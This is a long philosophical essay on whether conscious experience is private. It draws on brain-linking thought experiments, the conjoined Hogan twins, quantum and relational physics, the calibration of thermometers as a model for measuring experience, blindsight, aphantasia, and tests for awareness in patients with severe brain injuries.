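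McGinn is most puzzled that minds are "selectively hidden". Dark matter is invisible to everyone, but an ache is obvious to one person and invisible to the rest. He looks for an explanation but finds none. Size, speed and camouflage don't explain why other people can't see an ache. Some animals would benefit from hiding their intentions, but animals that never deceive anyone have equally private minds. Saying that minds are immaterial wouldn't help either, because people can still introspect their own.

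In a footnote, McGinn adds that he can't see his own pain either, even by staring at his foot. So a patient with a mirror can't see a toothache any more than a dentist can. To cross the barrier, the dentist would need to know about the ache as the patient does, without relying on sight. Some researchers think a connection between brains could make this possible.

### A cable between two brains

In a 1997 paper, the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher William Hirstein adapt the story of Mary to a colour-blind scientist. The scientist's eyes lack cones, the cells that respond to colour, but the colour-processing parts of the brain still work. The scientist shows a man a complete diagram of what happens in the man's brain when he looks at something red, and the man asks where the red is.

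Ramachandran and Hirstein, in *Three Laws of Qualia*, blame this barrier on translation. When the man says "red", he translates nerve impulses into English, and the experience gets lost. A brain scan is another translation. They propose avoiding translation by running a cable of neurons from the man's V4, a brain area involved in seeing colour, to the scientist's V4. The scientist might then see colour for the first time. They think a similar graft could, in principle, let a person find out what it is like for an electric fish to sense electric fields.

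They also suggest a version with only one person. Someone would block the fibres between the two halves of a newborn's brain, show colours only to the right half, and unblock the fibres at age 21 to find out whether the left half began to experience colour. This would be unethical, but every normal brain already contains a thick cable of neurons joining two large parts. It would be surprising if such cables could contribute to experience only when both ends were inside one skull.

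In *Mindmelding*, Hirstein (2008) argues that one person could directly experience another's conscious states. He thinks this would remove an obstacle to physicalism, because the apparent privacy of conscious states makes them unlike all other physical states.

But a cable carries nerve impulses, and the scientist's own V4 would respond to them. The scientist would learn what it is like to see some colour, which anyone with working cones can learn by looking at a coloured object. To conclude that red looks the same to the man, the scientist would have to reason from one brain to another, as a dentist who has had toothache already does about a patient's pain.

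The cable would achieve more if the two people shared a single experience, because there would then be no separate experiences to compare. But if it joined them so thoroughly that their minds combined into one, which *When Two Become One* describes as a "mind merger", there would be no other person for the scientist to learn about.

### What doctors have tested in the Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in 2006, are conjoined at the head. Dominus (2011), in *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?*, reports that brain images show what looks like a thin line between their brains. Their neurosurgeon calls it a thalamic bridge because he believes it connects one girl's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus relays most sensory signals to the rest of the brain.

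When the girls were two, the neurosurgeon covered Krista's eyes, attached electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light in Tatiana's eyes. The electrodes picked up a strong response from the back of Krista's brain, where visual processing takes place. The test also worked when the girls' roles were reversed. He did not publish the results, and some neuroscientists think such a test can't show precisely which part of the brain is responding, though most would agree that it shows some connection.

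The Maclean's article *Tatiana and Krista go to school* (2011) went further, stating that tests "confirm" that the twins can see through each other's eyes. But a response in Krista's brain does not establish that she saw a flash. The date of the visual tests is also uncertain, since Grierson's *What does the future hold for the Twins Who Share a Brain?* places them within months of the twins' birth.

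The rest of the evidence is mostly informal:

| What people report | Where the report comes from |
|---|---|
| Each twin's brain processes signals from some of the other's limbs | Brain scans described in a 2014 documentary |
| Each can tell where someone is touching the other | Demonstrations on film, with the twins' eyes covered |
| Each can see some of what the other sees | Demonstrations on film, and their mother |
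| One can taste what the other is eating | Film and family stories |
| They talk to each other in their heads | The twins themselves |

During five days with the family, Dominus tickled Tatiana's foot where Krista could not see it, and Krista said, "Now do me." Dominus also saw Tatiana put a hand below her own breastbone and say "Whoa!" when Krista drank quickly through a straw.

Accounts of some of the best-known stories differ. In Dominus's account, Krista likes ketchup, and Tatiana once tried to scrape it off her own tongue when she wasn't eating any. The philosopher Tom Cochrane (2020), in *A case of shared consciousness*, reports that Tatiana likes ketchup and Krista tries to stop her eating it. Their tastes may have changed, but philosophers also differ on a single scene in a 2017 documentary. In Cochrane's account, Krista says that Tatiana has a headache, while *Shared consciousness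 and asymmetry* reports that Krista says she has one herself and Tatiana says that Krista has it. Both accounts agree that Tatiana, when asked later who gets the headache, said that both sisters do.

Mind Hacks' *Best of both worlds* (2010) warns that special abilities reported by parents often vanish in formal tests. The twins can hear each other and feel each other move, and their neurosurgeon told Grierson that they exchange chemical messengers through the blood. A controlled test would have to rule out all these ways of passing information. Dominus and *Shared consciousness and asymmetry* both report that nobody had done such a test. The twins' step-grandfather told Dominus that he would not allow experiments that weren't for the girls' health.

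Cochrane proposes a harmless test of whether the twins can communicate silently. They would try to agree on a number between one and a thousand without speaking, then say it at the same moment. If they were choosing at random, they would match about once in a thousand tries, and three times in a row about once in a billion. Success would be strong evidence that information passes between them, but not that they share any experience.

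### One headache or two?

Suppose both twins really feel a headache that starts in Krista's head. Cochrane considers three possibilities: the twins might have one unified consciousness, separate streams that overlap, or separate streams with nothing in common. He thinks full unity is unlikely, because they have different preferences, sometimes fight, and can sleep at different times.

To explain overlap, he compares experiences to chords. One person might hear a D with an F sharp, and another the same D with an F natural. The chords sound different, but the D could be a single experience that belongs to both people. In the same way, the twins could share a single headache even if only Krista felt in control of her left arm.

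If their streams are entirely separate, there are two headaches. Signals might cross the bridge before either girl feels anything and then cause an ache in each, or Krista's ache might come first and cause a copy in Tatiana. Cochrane argues that nothing the twins say or do could settle whether there is one ache or two, because two perfectly matched aches would lead to the same reports as one shared ache. Brain scans would not settle it either, since activity in both brains at once could be one large process or two similar ones.

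He thinks scientists could in principle settle this by trying to change how the ache feels to one twin without changing how it feels to the other. There would be two aches if they could do this and one if they couldn't. But they would need far finer control over the brain than anyone has, and would have to be sure they had changed the ache itself and not the girl's attention to it or attitude towards it.

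Cochrane therefore falls back on a general argument about brains:

1. Neuroscientists have found no single place in the brain where everything comes together to become conscious.
2. So each part of an experience probably occurs wherever the brain processes that part.
3. The brain does some important processing of pain in the thalamus, and some even earlier.
4. If Krista is hurt, her brain does this processing before anything crosses the bridge, and Tatiana's brain relies on it.
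5. So at least part of the pain is a single experience that both girls have.

The second step is the weakest. Some theories imply that activity in the thalamus becomes conscious only by interacting with other parts of the brain, such as those involved in working memory, and the twins may not share those parts. Cochrane replies that what makes a pain conscious can be in a different place from the pain. He adds that copying the pain somewhere else would be wasteful for the brain, and that evolution tends to reuse what is already there.

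This reply may not be enough. If each girl's brain separately makes the same activity in Krista's thalamus conscious, there might still be two aches, just as there are two readings when two people read one newspaper. Cochrane makes a single shared pain a serious possibility, but it is too early to call it likely.

*Shared consciousness and asymmetry* argues that even if the twins shared a single pain, Tatiana could know that she herself was in pain just by feeling it. To know that Krista was in pain, she would also need to believe that when one of them hurts, the other usually does too. If a doctor told her that the link had stopped working, she would lose her reason for thinking that Krista was in pain, but she would still have reason to think that she herself was.

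This seems right, but the remaining difference is small. Tatiana would know exactly how Krista's headache felt and would be unsure only whether Krista was feeling it too. The uniqueness view, as its defenders usually put it, is about how the ache feels, so a shared headache would be a counterexample to the claim that nobody else can have access to an experience. It would also support the physicalist idea, which Márton and Tőzsér discuss, that exclusive access is an accident of how brains are connected. A copied headache would be much weaker evidence, because the twins would still have to assume that their two aches felt alike.

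### Quantum states and privacy

Physicists know of barriers in inanimate nature too. Nobody outside a black hole can receive a signal from inside it, although someone who fell in could look around. The inside is hidden from some observers but not others, as McGinn says minds are. But this depends on where the observers are, and two travellers could fall in together. In quantum mechanics, no observer can discover certain facts from a single object, however close they get.

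Georgiev (2020), in *Inner privacy of conscious experiences and quantum information*, proposes that experiences are private because they are quantum states of the brain. He means that nobody else can observe them and that nobody can convey in words what they are like. He argues that nothing in classical physics is private, because everything in it can in principle be observed and described. Quantum physicists, by contrast, distinguish a system's state from the quantities they can measure. A surgeon can measure a great deal in the brain of someone eating chocolate, but on this view the taste belongs to the state, which the surgeon can't observe.

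The simplest quantum system is a qubit, which gives one of two results, 0 or 1, when someone measures it. Before the measurement, its state can be any combination of the two:

|ψ⟩ = cos(θ/2) |0⟩ + e^(iφ) sin(θ/2) |1⟩

The angles θ and φ work like latitude and longitude on a globe, with |0⟩ at the north pole and |1⟩ at the south pole. Each angle can take any value in its range, so writing the state down exactly could take infinitely many digits.

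The probability of getting 0 is cos²(θ/2). If θ is 60° and φ is 90°, the probability is 75 per cent. Suppose a physicist who doesn't know the angles measures this qubit once and gets 0. This one bit of information rules out only one point on the globe, the south pole. Measuring again doesn't help, because the first measurement leaves the qubit in the state |0⟩, so every later one gives 0.

According to Holevo's theorem, nobody can extract more than *n* bits from *n* qubits. Describing the state of ten qubits can take 2,046 numbers, but measuring them yields at most ten bits. Georgiev thinks this explains why patients can say some things about their aches, such as whether they are mild or severe, but not everything.

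### What many copies reveal

Physicists can work out a qubit's state if they have enough copies of it. Suppose a machine prepares 30,000 qubits, all with θ at 60° and φ at 90°. A physicist measures 10,000 of them in the way just described and gets 0 about 75 per cent of the time, typically to within half a percentage point, which is enough to estimate θ. The physicist then uses the other 20,000 for two different kinds of measurement. One gives each of its two results about half the time, and the other gives the same result about 93 per cent of the time. The physicist can work out φ from these results together. With more copies, the physicist could determine both angles as precisely as anyone liked.

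A qubit's state can be put into words. The person who prepared it can tell a colleague the two angles that specify the state, such as 60 and 90 degrees, and the colleague can prepare another qubit in the same state. If Jackson's original argument about Mary is right, no description could convey what red looks like to someone who has never seen it.

Georgiev could reply that nobody can make copies of a patient's brain. Physicists have proved that an unknown quantum state cannot be copied, and no machine produces identical brains. But the molecule in the pebble is also in an unknown quantum state. If being impossible to copy were enough to make something private, the molecule would be as private as the toothache. Georgiev accepts a version of this conclusion, since he thinks all quantum particles have some elementary form of experience.

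For those who don't, the proposal leaves out what makes privacy puzzling, which is that the patient knows about the ache even though others can't observe it. Nothing suggests that a qubit knows its own angles.

There is also no evidence that experiences are quantum states. Georgiev admits that the two seem to be unobservable for different reasons. The mathematics of quantum theory implies that nobody can observe an unknown state, but people learn from dealing with one another that they can't observe each other's experiences. He identifies the two because this would make physics consistent with the privacy of experience, not because of any experiment on brains. The comparison does establish that experience is not the only thing that can't be observed.

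### Facts that hold only for some

Rovelli, who regards the privacy of experience as an ordinary difference of perspective, also developed relational quantum mechanics, an interpretation in which physical systems have properties only in relation to other systems. Suppose a physicist in a sealed laboratory measures a qubit and gets 0. For the physicist, the qubit is now in the state |0⟩. For a colleague outside, who has not yet interacted with anything in the laboratory, the qubit and the physicist are still in a combination of two possibilities. Neither description is mistaken. If all physical facts are relative in this way, it may seem less strange that an ache exists for the patient and not for the dentist.

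Goff replies in *Putting Consciousness First* that "perspective" is being used in two senses. People who say that a bat has a perspective mean that there is something it is like to be the bat, whereas Rovelli means that physicists can describe a physical system only in relation to other systems. A molecule could have a perspective in Rovelli's sense and feel nothing. Goff adds that even if relational physics explained why experiences belong to someone, it would not explain their qualities, such as the smell of coffee.

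Goff is right about the word, and he suspects that Rovelli would agree, since Rovelli is not a panpsychist. But Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics, if correct, would still serve a more modest purpose, which is to rebut the argument that an ache can't be physical because physical facts must be the same for everyone.

Bradley Love, in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026), objects that relational physics is less perspectival than it looks. The facts may differ from one system to another, but the laws that connect them are the same for everyone. Einstein's theory of relativity offers a simpler example of such a law. If a bond in the pebble takes a time *t* to vibrate once according to someone holding the stone, then for someone flying past at speed *v* it takes

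t′ = t / √(1 − v²/c²)

where *c* is the speed of light. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, a vibration of 10 femtoseconds lasts 12.5 femtoseconds. Anyone can do this calculation, whether or not they are moving. Love argues that there is no similar rule for getting from a description of a patient's neurons to the patient's experience.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the formula converts one description into another. The person holding the pebble can use it to work out what the traveller will measure without being on the spaceship. A fairer test is whether the dentist could use a formula to work out how the ache feels. No one has any idea how to write one, but this is the gap in description that Levine and Jackson pointed out, not a separate barrier.

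### First-personal facts

DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, suggest that what scientists leave out may be a kind of fact rather than a kind of property. When a patient says "I have a toothache", the dentist can agree that the patient has one, which is a third-personal fact that holds for both of them. But "I have a toothache" is true for the patient and false for the dentist. Most philosophers think that "I have a toothache", said by the patient, and "the patient has a toothache" are two ways of stating one fact. Some, whom DeBrota and List call first-personal realists, think that the patient's version states a further fact, which holds only from the patient's point of view.

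If first-personal facts exist, they are hard to fit into the usual scientific picture of the world. DeBrota and List break that picture into three assumptions: there is only one world, the facts in it are consistent with one another, and they hold outright, not just relative to someone. But "I have a toothache" and "I do not have a toothache" can't both hold outright in one consistent world, so anyone who accepts first-personal facts has to give up one of the assumptions. Such facts might hold only relative to a subject, reality might consist of fragments that are inconsistent with one another, or each subject might have a world of their own. Dualism doesn't avoid the problem, because dualists usually add non-physical properties to the same single world.

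DeBrota and List argue that quantum mechanics, under certain assumptions, conflicts with the same three ideas. Rovelli's interpretation, for example, gives up the idea that facts hold outright. DeBrota and List don't claim that either puzzle solves the other, and they mention Chalmers's joke that people who link the two are following a "Law of Minimization of Mystery". If they are right about the parallel, quantum mechanics, like experience, fits badly into a world of facts that are the same for everyone.

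Even if first-personal facts exist, they do not make the ache itself hidden. When a patient says "I have a toothache", the first-personal fact the patient states does not hold from the dentist's point of view, so the dentist is not failing to discover it.

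## Whether experience can be measured as temperature was

John Searle (1998), in *How to study consciousness scientifically*, argues that pain can be studied objectively even though it exists only when somebody feels it. He distinguishes two senses of "objective". A claim is objective if its truth doesn't depend on anyone's tastes or opinions, which is true of "Rembrandt was born in 1606" but not of "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens". A thing is objective if it would exist even if nobody experienced it, as mountains and hydrogen atoms would. Searle's back pain isn't objective in the second sense, because it exists only for him, but the claim that he has it is objective in the first.

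Searle accepts that nobody else can observe his pain, and points out that nobody can observe electrons or the Big Bang either. He seems right that pain can be studied objectively without contradiction. But a dentist couldn't use this argument to find out whether a patient's ache is mild or severe.

People who studied heat once had a similar problem, because they could judge temperature only by how hot or cold things felt. They used those feelings to build thermometers, which later showed that the feelings were sometimes wrong. If scientists could do the same for experience, the parity view would gain a good deal of support.

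### Is a report public evidence?

Alvin Goldman (1997), in *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness*, examines the traditional rule that scientific evidence must come from methods that different investigators can use and that lead them to agree. Introspection seems to break this rule, because only the person who has an ache can introspect it. But psychologists routinely rely on people's reports about their own minds. Goldman would rather give up the rule than the reports. He also rejects a weaker rule, which lets scientists use a private method only if someone has publicly checked that it is reliable.

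Gualtiero Piccinini (2010), in *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies*, wants to keep the rule that scientific methods must be public. He thinks that without it, scientists would have to accept the study of auras. Some people claim that anyone who stares at the middle of a person's forehead for 30 seconds will see a coloured halo, but most who try it see no halo. An astronomer who is the only person to see a flash in the sky is in a better position, because any other skilled observer looking the same way would have seen it too.

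Piccinini argues that reports satisfy the rule because the scientist, not the patient, is the observer. On his view, the patient works like a measuring instrument, and "seven out of ten" is a reading. He considers this reading public in the way Dennett said reports are. Ludwig and Michel (2019) similarly compare introspection to a scientific apparatus whose outputs are public.

This is a good defence of using reports in science, but it doesn't make the ache itself any more accessible to others. Piccinini accepts that only the patient has the ache and that the patient's access to it is more direct than anyone else's. Two dentists who hear the patient say "seven" can agree about what the patient said even if the report is inaccurate, just as two people can agree about the reading on a broken thermometer. The value of the report therefore depends on whether anyone can check the patient's accuracy.

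### Checking the instrument

Piccinini's main example is Fran, a participant in research by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt. In his method, a beeper sounds at random moments during the day, and participants write down what they were experiencing just before the beep. An investigator interviews them about it the next day. Fran reported up to ten visual images at once, some of which seemed to last for days. She also reported no division between figure and background.

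Hurlburt predicted that an ambiguous drawing, such as one most people see first as a vase and then as two faces, would not switch back and forth for Fran. He tested this and was right. Fran also used to watch three television sets at once, and could count money while taking part in one conversation and listening to another.

The drawing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fran presumably had to tell Hurlburt whether it switched, so he was checking one of her reports against another. The money and the conversations are better evidence, since anyone could check how well she kept up. But they show only that Fran could handle several streams of information at once, not that she also had several streams of experience.

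McKilliam's *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* describes different ways people can misreport their experiences. They may make slips, such as pressing the wrong button, which researchers can largely cancel out by averaging over many trials. People also use words differently, so one person may report a "brief glimpse" where another would report "no experience", and these differences are harder to remove. People may also be mistaken about the experience itself. Someone absorbed in a task, for example, has to break off from it to examine what being absorbed is like.

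Ramm, who defends experiments that people perform on their own experience, shows that critics of introspection often make a misleading comparison between two psychology laboratories of about a century ago. The critics say that Edward Titchener's laboratory found more than 44,000 distinguishable sensations and Oswald Külpe's fewer than 12,000. The lower total leaves out Külpe's smells, and only the figures for tastes and tones are directly comparable. Both laboratories found four tastes. Titchener's counted 11,600 tones and Külpe's 11,063, a difference of about 5 per cent.

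Other evidence sometimes shows that a sincere report is wrong. Patients with the rare condition Anton's syndrome insist that they can see, but they hold out the wrong hand when a doctor offers to shake hands, and describe a tie the doctor isn't wearing. They have severe damage to the visual cortex, and their descriptions are stereotyped, as if they were guessing what an examination room usually contains. Pauen (2023), in *Mental measurement and the introspective privilege*, concludes that the best explanation is that these patients are blind and unknowingly making up what they describe.

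Pauen sometimes accepts people's reports of their own experience. For example, badly wounded people under great stress may say that they feel no pain. He thinks they are probably right, because nerve circuits in the spinal cord can block pain signals before they reach the brain.

The psychologist Morten Overgaard objects that all this other evidence itself depends on reports. Researchers know what damage to the visual cortex does to experience largely because other patients have told them. He concludes that a measure built on reports can never be more accurate than the reports. Pauen answers that we can trust reports in general while rejecting particular ones for good reasons. The history of the thermometer gives a fuller answer.

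### How thermometers came to correct hands

Goldman later raised a worry much like Overgaard's. Suppose scientists find something in the brain that rises and falls with what people report. Goldman argued that this brain measure would not validate the reports unless it was itself an accurate measure of consciousness, and that nobody could establish its accuracy without relying on reports. Michel, in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, calls this a fallacy, because people can improve one imperfect measure by comparing it with another. He supports this with Hasok Chang's history of temperature measurement.

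The first instruments, called thermoscopes, showed whether something was hotter or colder but had no scale. People trusted them because they usually agreed with touch, though people also knew that touch could be wrong. If you put one hand in warm water and the other in cold water, then put both in a bucket of lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. Michel calls the assumption that it can't be both the principle of single value, which is that nothing can be in two incompatible states at once. A thermoscope doesn't give two incompatible readings for the same bucket, so it was more reliable than touch in cases like this.

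Adding a scale caused new problems. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of notes on Chang's book, compares thermometers filled with three different liquids. The thermometers agree at the two fixed points, 0 and 100 °C, but disagree everywhere in between.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Nobody could check a thermometer against the true temperature, because only thermometers could measure it. The French physicist Victor Regnault therefore looked for a kind of thermometer whose readings stayed the same when he changed how he built it. He and others tried different liquids, gases and types of glass, and the air thermometer proved the most consistent. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* notes that this was not a final proof, because there was always something else to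 vary, so at some point Regnault had to judge that the agreement was good enough.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the original. Perrin's argument for molecules also relied on agreement between imperfect methods.

McKilliam thinks the three-bucket case does not quite answer Overgaard, because the sensations in the two hands conflict before anyone uses an instrument. He suggests a different case, in which you put your hand in one bucket and it feels cold, then in a second bucket and it feels much warmer, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Your sensations could both be accurate, since two buckets can differ in temperature. But if the thermometer nearly always agrees with touch, and nobody can find anything wrong with it, the best explanation is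 that your sense of touch was wrong. This answers Overgaard, at least in principle, because people first trusted the thermometer for its agreement with touch, and now its readings give them a reason to reject what they feel.

### Two signs of awareness

Michel proposes two starting points for measuring experience. The first is that the better people can respond to something, the more likely they are to be conscious of it. The second is that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. Neither is always true, but Michel thinks researchers can use each to correct the other. This is calibration, which means correcting one measuring procedure against another when neither is known to be right.

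Researchers often measure how well people respond with a number called d′ (pronounced "d prime"). Suppose a faint light appears on half the trials in an experiment, and a person has to say each time whether it appeared. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the person says "yes" when there was a light, and the false-alarm rate is how often they say "yes" when there wasn't. The function z turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 16 per cent becomes about −1. Someone with a hit rate of 84 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent has a d′ of about 2. So does someone with a hit rate of 50 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2.3 per cent. They are equally good at detecting the light, but the second person is more reluctant to say "yes".

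Reluctance also affects what people say about their experiences, and researchers have tried to correct for it. In an experiment that Michel describes, Stephen Fleming and Raymond Dolan briefly showed people strings of letters and asked whether each was a word. The participants then bet either £5 or 50p that they were right. Betting gives people a reason to be careful, but those who hate losing money may bet low even when they saw the word quite well. Fleming and Dolan calculated how people would bet if they cared equally about gains and losses, and if they cared more about losses. The participants bet like people who cared more about losses, so other researchers designed a version in which nobody could lose money.

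Here the researchers found the error by modelling the instrument, much as physicists correct atomic clocks by calculating the effects of magnetic fields and colliding atoms. But a bet measures confidence, and a person might be confident of an answer without having seen anything.

Michel therefore prefers to say that these methods detect consciousness rather than measure it. Measuring something means assigning it a quantity, and most of these experiments only test whether someone was conscious of a stimulus. *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, another of Michel's papers, discusses a scale on which people rate how clearly they saw something. Researchers need to know whether the ratings reflect how clearly people saw it, just as Regnault needed to know whether the expansion of air reflected temperature. The same question applies to pain ratings. A patient who says "six" one day and "three" the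 next has probably improved, but nobody has shown that the pain is half as bad.

### Blindsight

Michel's two principles conflict in a condition called blindsight. People with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive most signals from the eyes, may say that they see nothing in part of their field of view. But when researchers ask them to guess, some can locate or identify things there much more often than they would by chance. Their success suggests that they are conscious of these things, but their denials suggest otherwise.

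Michel sides with blindsight patients' denials that they see, because people who could see something would probably be able to tell. If the denials are correct, d′ is misleading in blindsight. A report-based procedure that agreed with d′ in ordinary cases and also got blindsight right would then be better than d′, as the thermoscope was better than touch.

The philosopher Ian Phillips thinks the patients do see things, though poorly, and are reluctant to say so. A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose someone has a d′ of 1 and says "yes" on only one in a thousand trials without a light. The standard theory predicts that this person would say "yes" on only about 2 per cent of trials with a light, which looks very much like blindness. But if the light always appeared at one of two moments and the person had to choose which, they would be right about 76 per cent of the time.

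Michel and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau reply that reluctance explains some of the findings but not all of them. They argue that some patients clearly lacked awareness relative to how well they could tell things apart. They also think that apparent reluctance to say "yes" can sometimes reflect a difference in what people see. That is a fair point, but it makes the dispute harder to settle, because you cannot tell from d′ alone whether someone sees less or is just more reluctant to report seeing.

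This dispute has no counterpart to the principle of single value in the bucket case. Someone who identifies a shape and denies seeing it hasn't contradicted themselves. McKilliam compares the situation to hearing from one friend that it is raining and from another that it isn't. If you think the friends are equally reliable and have no other evidence, you should believe neither. There is plenty of other evidence in Anton's syndrome, but in blindsight researchers tend to trust whichever sign fits the theory of consciousness they already prefer.

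It may not help to keep correcting each measure against the other. In *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, McKilliam explains why with a comparison that Chang suggested, Newton's method for solving equations. To solve x² = 4 by this method, you guess a value for x and then improve it with the formula

new x = (x + 4/x) / 2

If you start at 1, you get 2.5, then 2.05, then about 2.0006, approaching 2. If you start at −1, you get the same numbers with minus signs, approaching −2, so two people who started on opposite sides of zero would never agree, however carefully they worked.

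McKilliam worries that consciousness researchers who begin by trusting reports may end up studying the processes that make information available for reasoning and speech, while those who begin by trusting performance may end up studying perceptual processing. Both kinds of process are real, and both groups could make steady progress. With temperature, people who started with slightly different standards could still reach the same result because there was only one thing to find.

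The comparison is imperfect, because 2 and −2 both solve the equation, but Phillips and Michel can't both be right. They disagree about whether it is like anything for these patients to be shown a shape. So even if the two groups never agreed, there could still be a fact to discover, though these methods might be unable to discover it.

### Checking reports of mental images

The prospects for measuring experience are better when many signs go together. Most people report something like a faint visual experience when they imagine their house, but some, called aphantasics, report none.

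McKilliam describes three tests that support these reports. When people look at a green pattern with one eye and a red pattern with the other, they see the two patterns alternately. Imagining green beforehand makes most people more likely to see green first, but this effect was almost absent in people who reported no imagery (aphantasics). Most people's pupils respond to the brightness of things they imagine, but aphantasics' pupils do not. In the third test, which measured how well skin conducts electricity, aphantasics reacted normally to frightening pictures but less than other people to frightening stories.

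Suppose someone claimed to have vivid images but showed none of these effects. If nobody could find a fault in the tests, McKilliam thinks the best explanation would be that this person was mistaken. The reverse case is harder, because someone who denied having images but showed all three effects might either be wrong about their experience or have unconscious mental images. McKilliam suggests looking for a distinct group of such people who differ from everyone else both in how they think and in their brains. If a thorough search found no such group, the best explanation would be that the person's report was wrong.

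Some of the evidence fits less well. Most people take longer to rotate a shape in their minds the further they have to turn it, and one study found the same pattern in people who scored low for imagery. Even so, the tests give researchers signs they can use to challenge a particular report without distrusting reports in general. They seem to have no such signs for blindsight.

### Patients who cannot answer

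Some people with severe brain injuries open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking, but show no sign of understanding anything. Doctors traditionally call this a vegetative state. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a 23-year-old woman who had been in this condition for five months after a road accident. They scanned her brain while asking her to imagine either playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house. The two tasks activated different parts of her brain, and each activated the same parts as in healthy volunteers.

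Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have triggered the brain activity automatically. Owen's team replied that the activity lasted 30 seconds at a time, until they told her to rest, which would be surprising for an automatic response to a word. In 2010, Martin Monti, Owen and others reported testing 54 patients with severely impaired consciousness, five of whom could change their brain activity on request. One of the five could also answer questions by imagining tennis for "yes" and walking through a house or along streets for "no". He was asked six questions whose answers the researchers already knew. He answered five correctly, and they detected no answer to the sixth.

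The largest study so far is *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), by Yelena Bodien and colleagues. They studied 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres in several countries. They asked patients to perform tasks such as imagining opening and closing a hand, and looked for a response with brain scans, scalp electrodes or both.

| Patients' response to commands at the bedside | Number of patients | Brain activity showed that they followed commands |
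|---|---|---|
| No visible response | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| Visible response | 112 | 43 (38%) |

The first row attracted most of the attention because it means that one in four patients who seemed unable to follow commands could do so in their minds. The second row shows that the test missed 62 per cent of the people who could visibly follow commands, perhaps because the tasks require steady attention for several minutes.

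A positive result is much more informative than a negative one. Suppose patients who can follow commands pass the test 38 per cent of the time, and patients who can't pass it 5 per cent of the time by chance. If a doctor initially thinks both possibilities are equally likely, a positive result makes the odds 7.6 to 1 that the patient can follow commands. A negative result lowers the odds only to about 2 to 3, which doesn't justify concluding that the patient is unconscious and feels no pain.

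In 2025, a team at Stony Brook University tried a cheaper method. They asked 37 patients with recent brain injuries to do things like open their eyes, and used a computer to track tiny movements in their faces. On average, the computer detected responses about four days before doctors did. This tests for the same ability as the brain scans, but it can help only patients who can still move their faces a little.

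All these methods detect whether someone can follow an instruction. To conclude that the patient is conscious, doctors must assume that people cannot understand a request, remember it and act on it for half a minute without being conscious. This assumption is a version of Michel's first principle, and it is much more plausible here than in blindsight, where patients only have to guess. The evidence for it comes from people who can report what they experience, so these methods also depend on reports.

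Patients who can answer questions provide more evidence, because their answers are reports of their experience. In 2012, the BBC reported that Owen had asked Scott Routley, who had seemed to be in a vegetative state for more than ten years, whether he was in pain. Routley's brain activity indicated that he was not. The scan let Routley answer the question but did not show the absence of pain itself, so Owen's evidence was as good as a dentist's when a patient shakes their head.

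### Testing two theories against each other

Another way to assess patients who can't report their experiences would be to find the right theory of consciousness and apply it to them. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a 2025 Nature paper by the Cogitate Consortium, is the most ambitious attempt to test such theories. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain makes information about it widely available, a process in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has a major role. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and its supporters expect to find this mainly at the back of the cortex.

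Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what each one predicted, and researchers committed to neither ran the experiments. Of the 256 participants, 120 were studied in brain scanners, 102 with magnetic sensors around the head, and 34 through electrodes already in their brains for epilepsy treatment. The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button when they saw certain targets.

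| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Areas at the back of the brain stay active for as long as the picture is visible | Some did |
| Integrated information | Those areas stay synchronized with one another throughout | No good evidence of this |
| Global workspace | The prefrontal cortex carries information about what people see | It carried information about the kind of picture, but not about which way a face was turned |
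| Global workspace | The prefrontal cortex becomes active again when the picture disappears | Almost no sign of this |

The results counted against both theories, but neither side gave up. Supporters of integrated information theory can say that the electrodes covered only small patches of the brain and could have missed the synchronization. Supporters of the workspace theory can say that people may not have noticed the pictures disappear. In 2023, after the first results came out, 124 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that the experiments had not tested the theory's central claims, only predictions made by some of its supporters.

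McKilliam expected something like this. Experiments are best at deciding between theories when everyone agrees about which cases are conscious, but the theories differ most over the disputed cases. Researchers may then use their preferred theory to interpret the result. McKilliam also notes that such collaborations between rivals have seldom led to agreement in other sciences.

The Cogitate researchers avoided disputed cases by using pictures that everyone could see clearly. This made the results easier to interpret, but it meant that they compared different conscious experiences with one another, not conscious perception with unconscious perception. They also had to assume that people kept experiencing a picture for as long as it stayed on the screen. That assumption is debatable if someone's attention wandered after half a second, because researchers disagree about whether people are conscious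 of things they aren't attending to. So the experiment can identify which brain activity accompanies seeing a face, but it can't by itself show which of that activity the experience depends on.

The same problem is harder with animals, because they cannot report anything. McKilliam suggests looking for groups of abilities that go with conscious perception in people, such as quickly learning that a rule has changed. If fish had these abilities, and lost them under the same conditions that make people stop seeing a picture, that would be evidence that fish have experiences. In his post *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel endorses Michel's more sceptical view that an animal isn't necessarily conscious just because it can learn in ways that go with consciousness in people.

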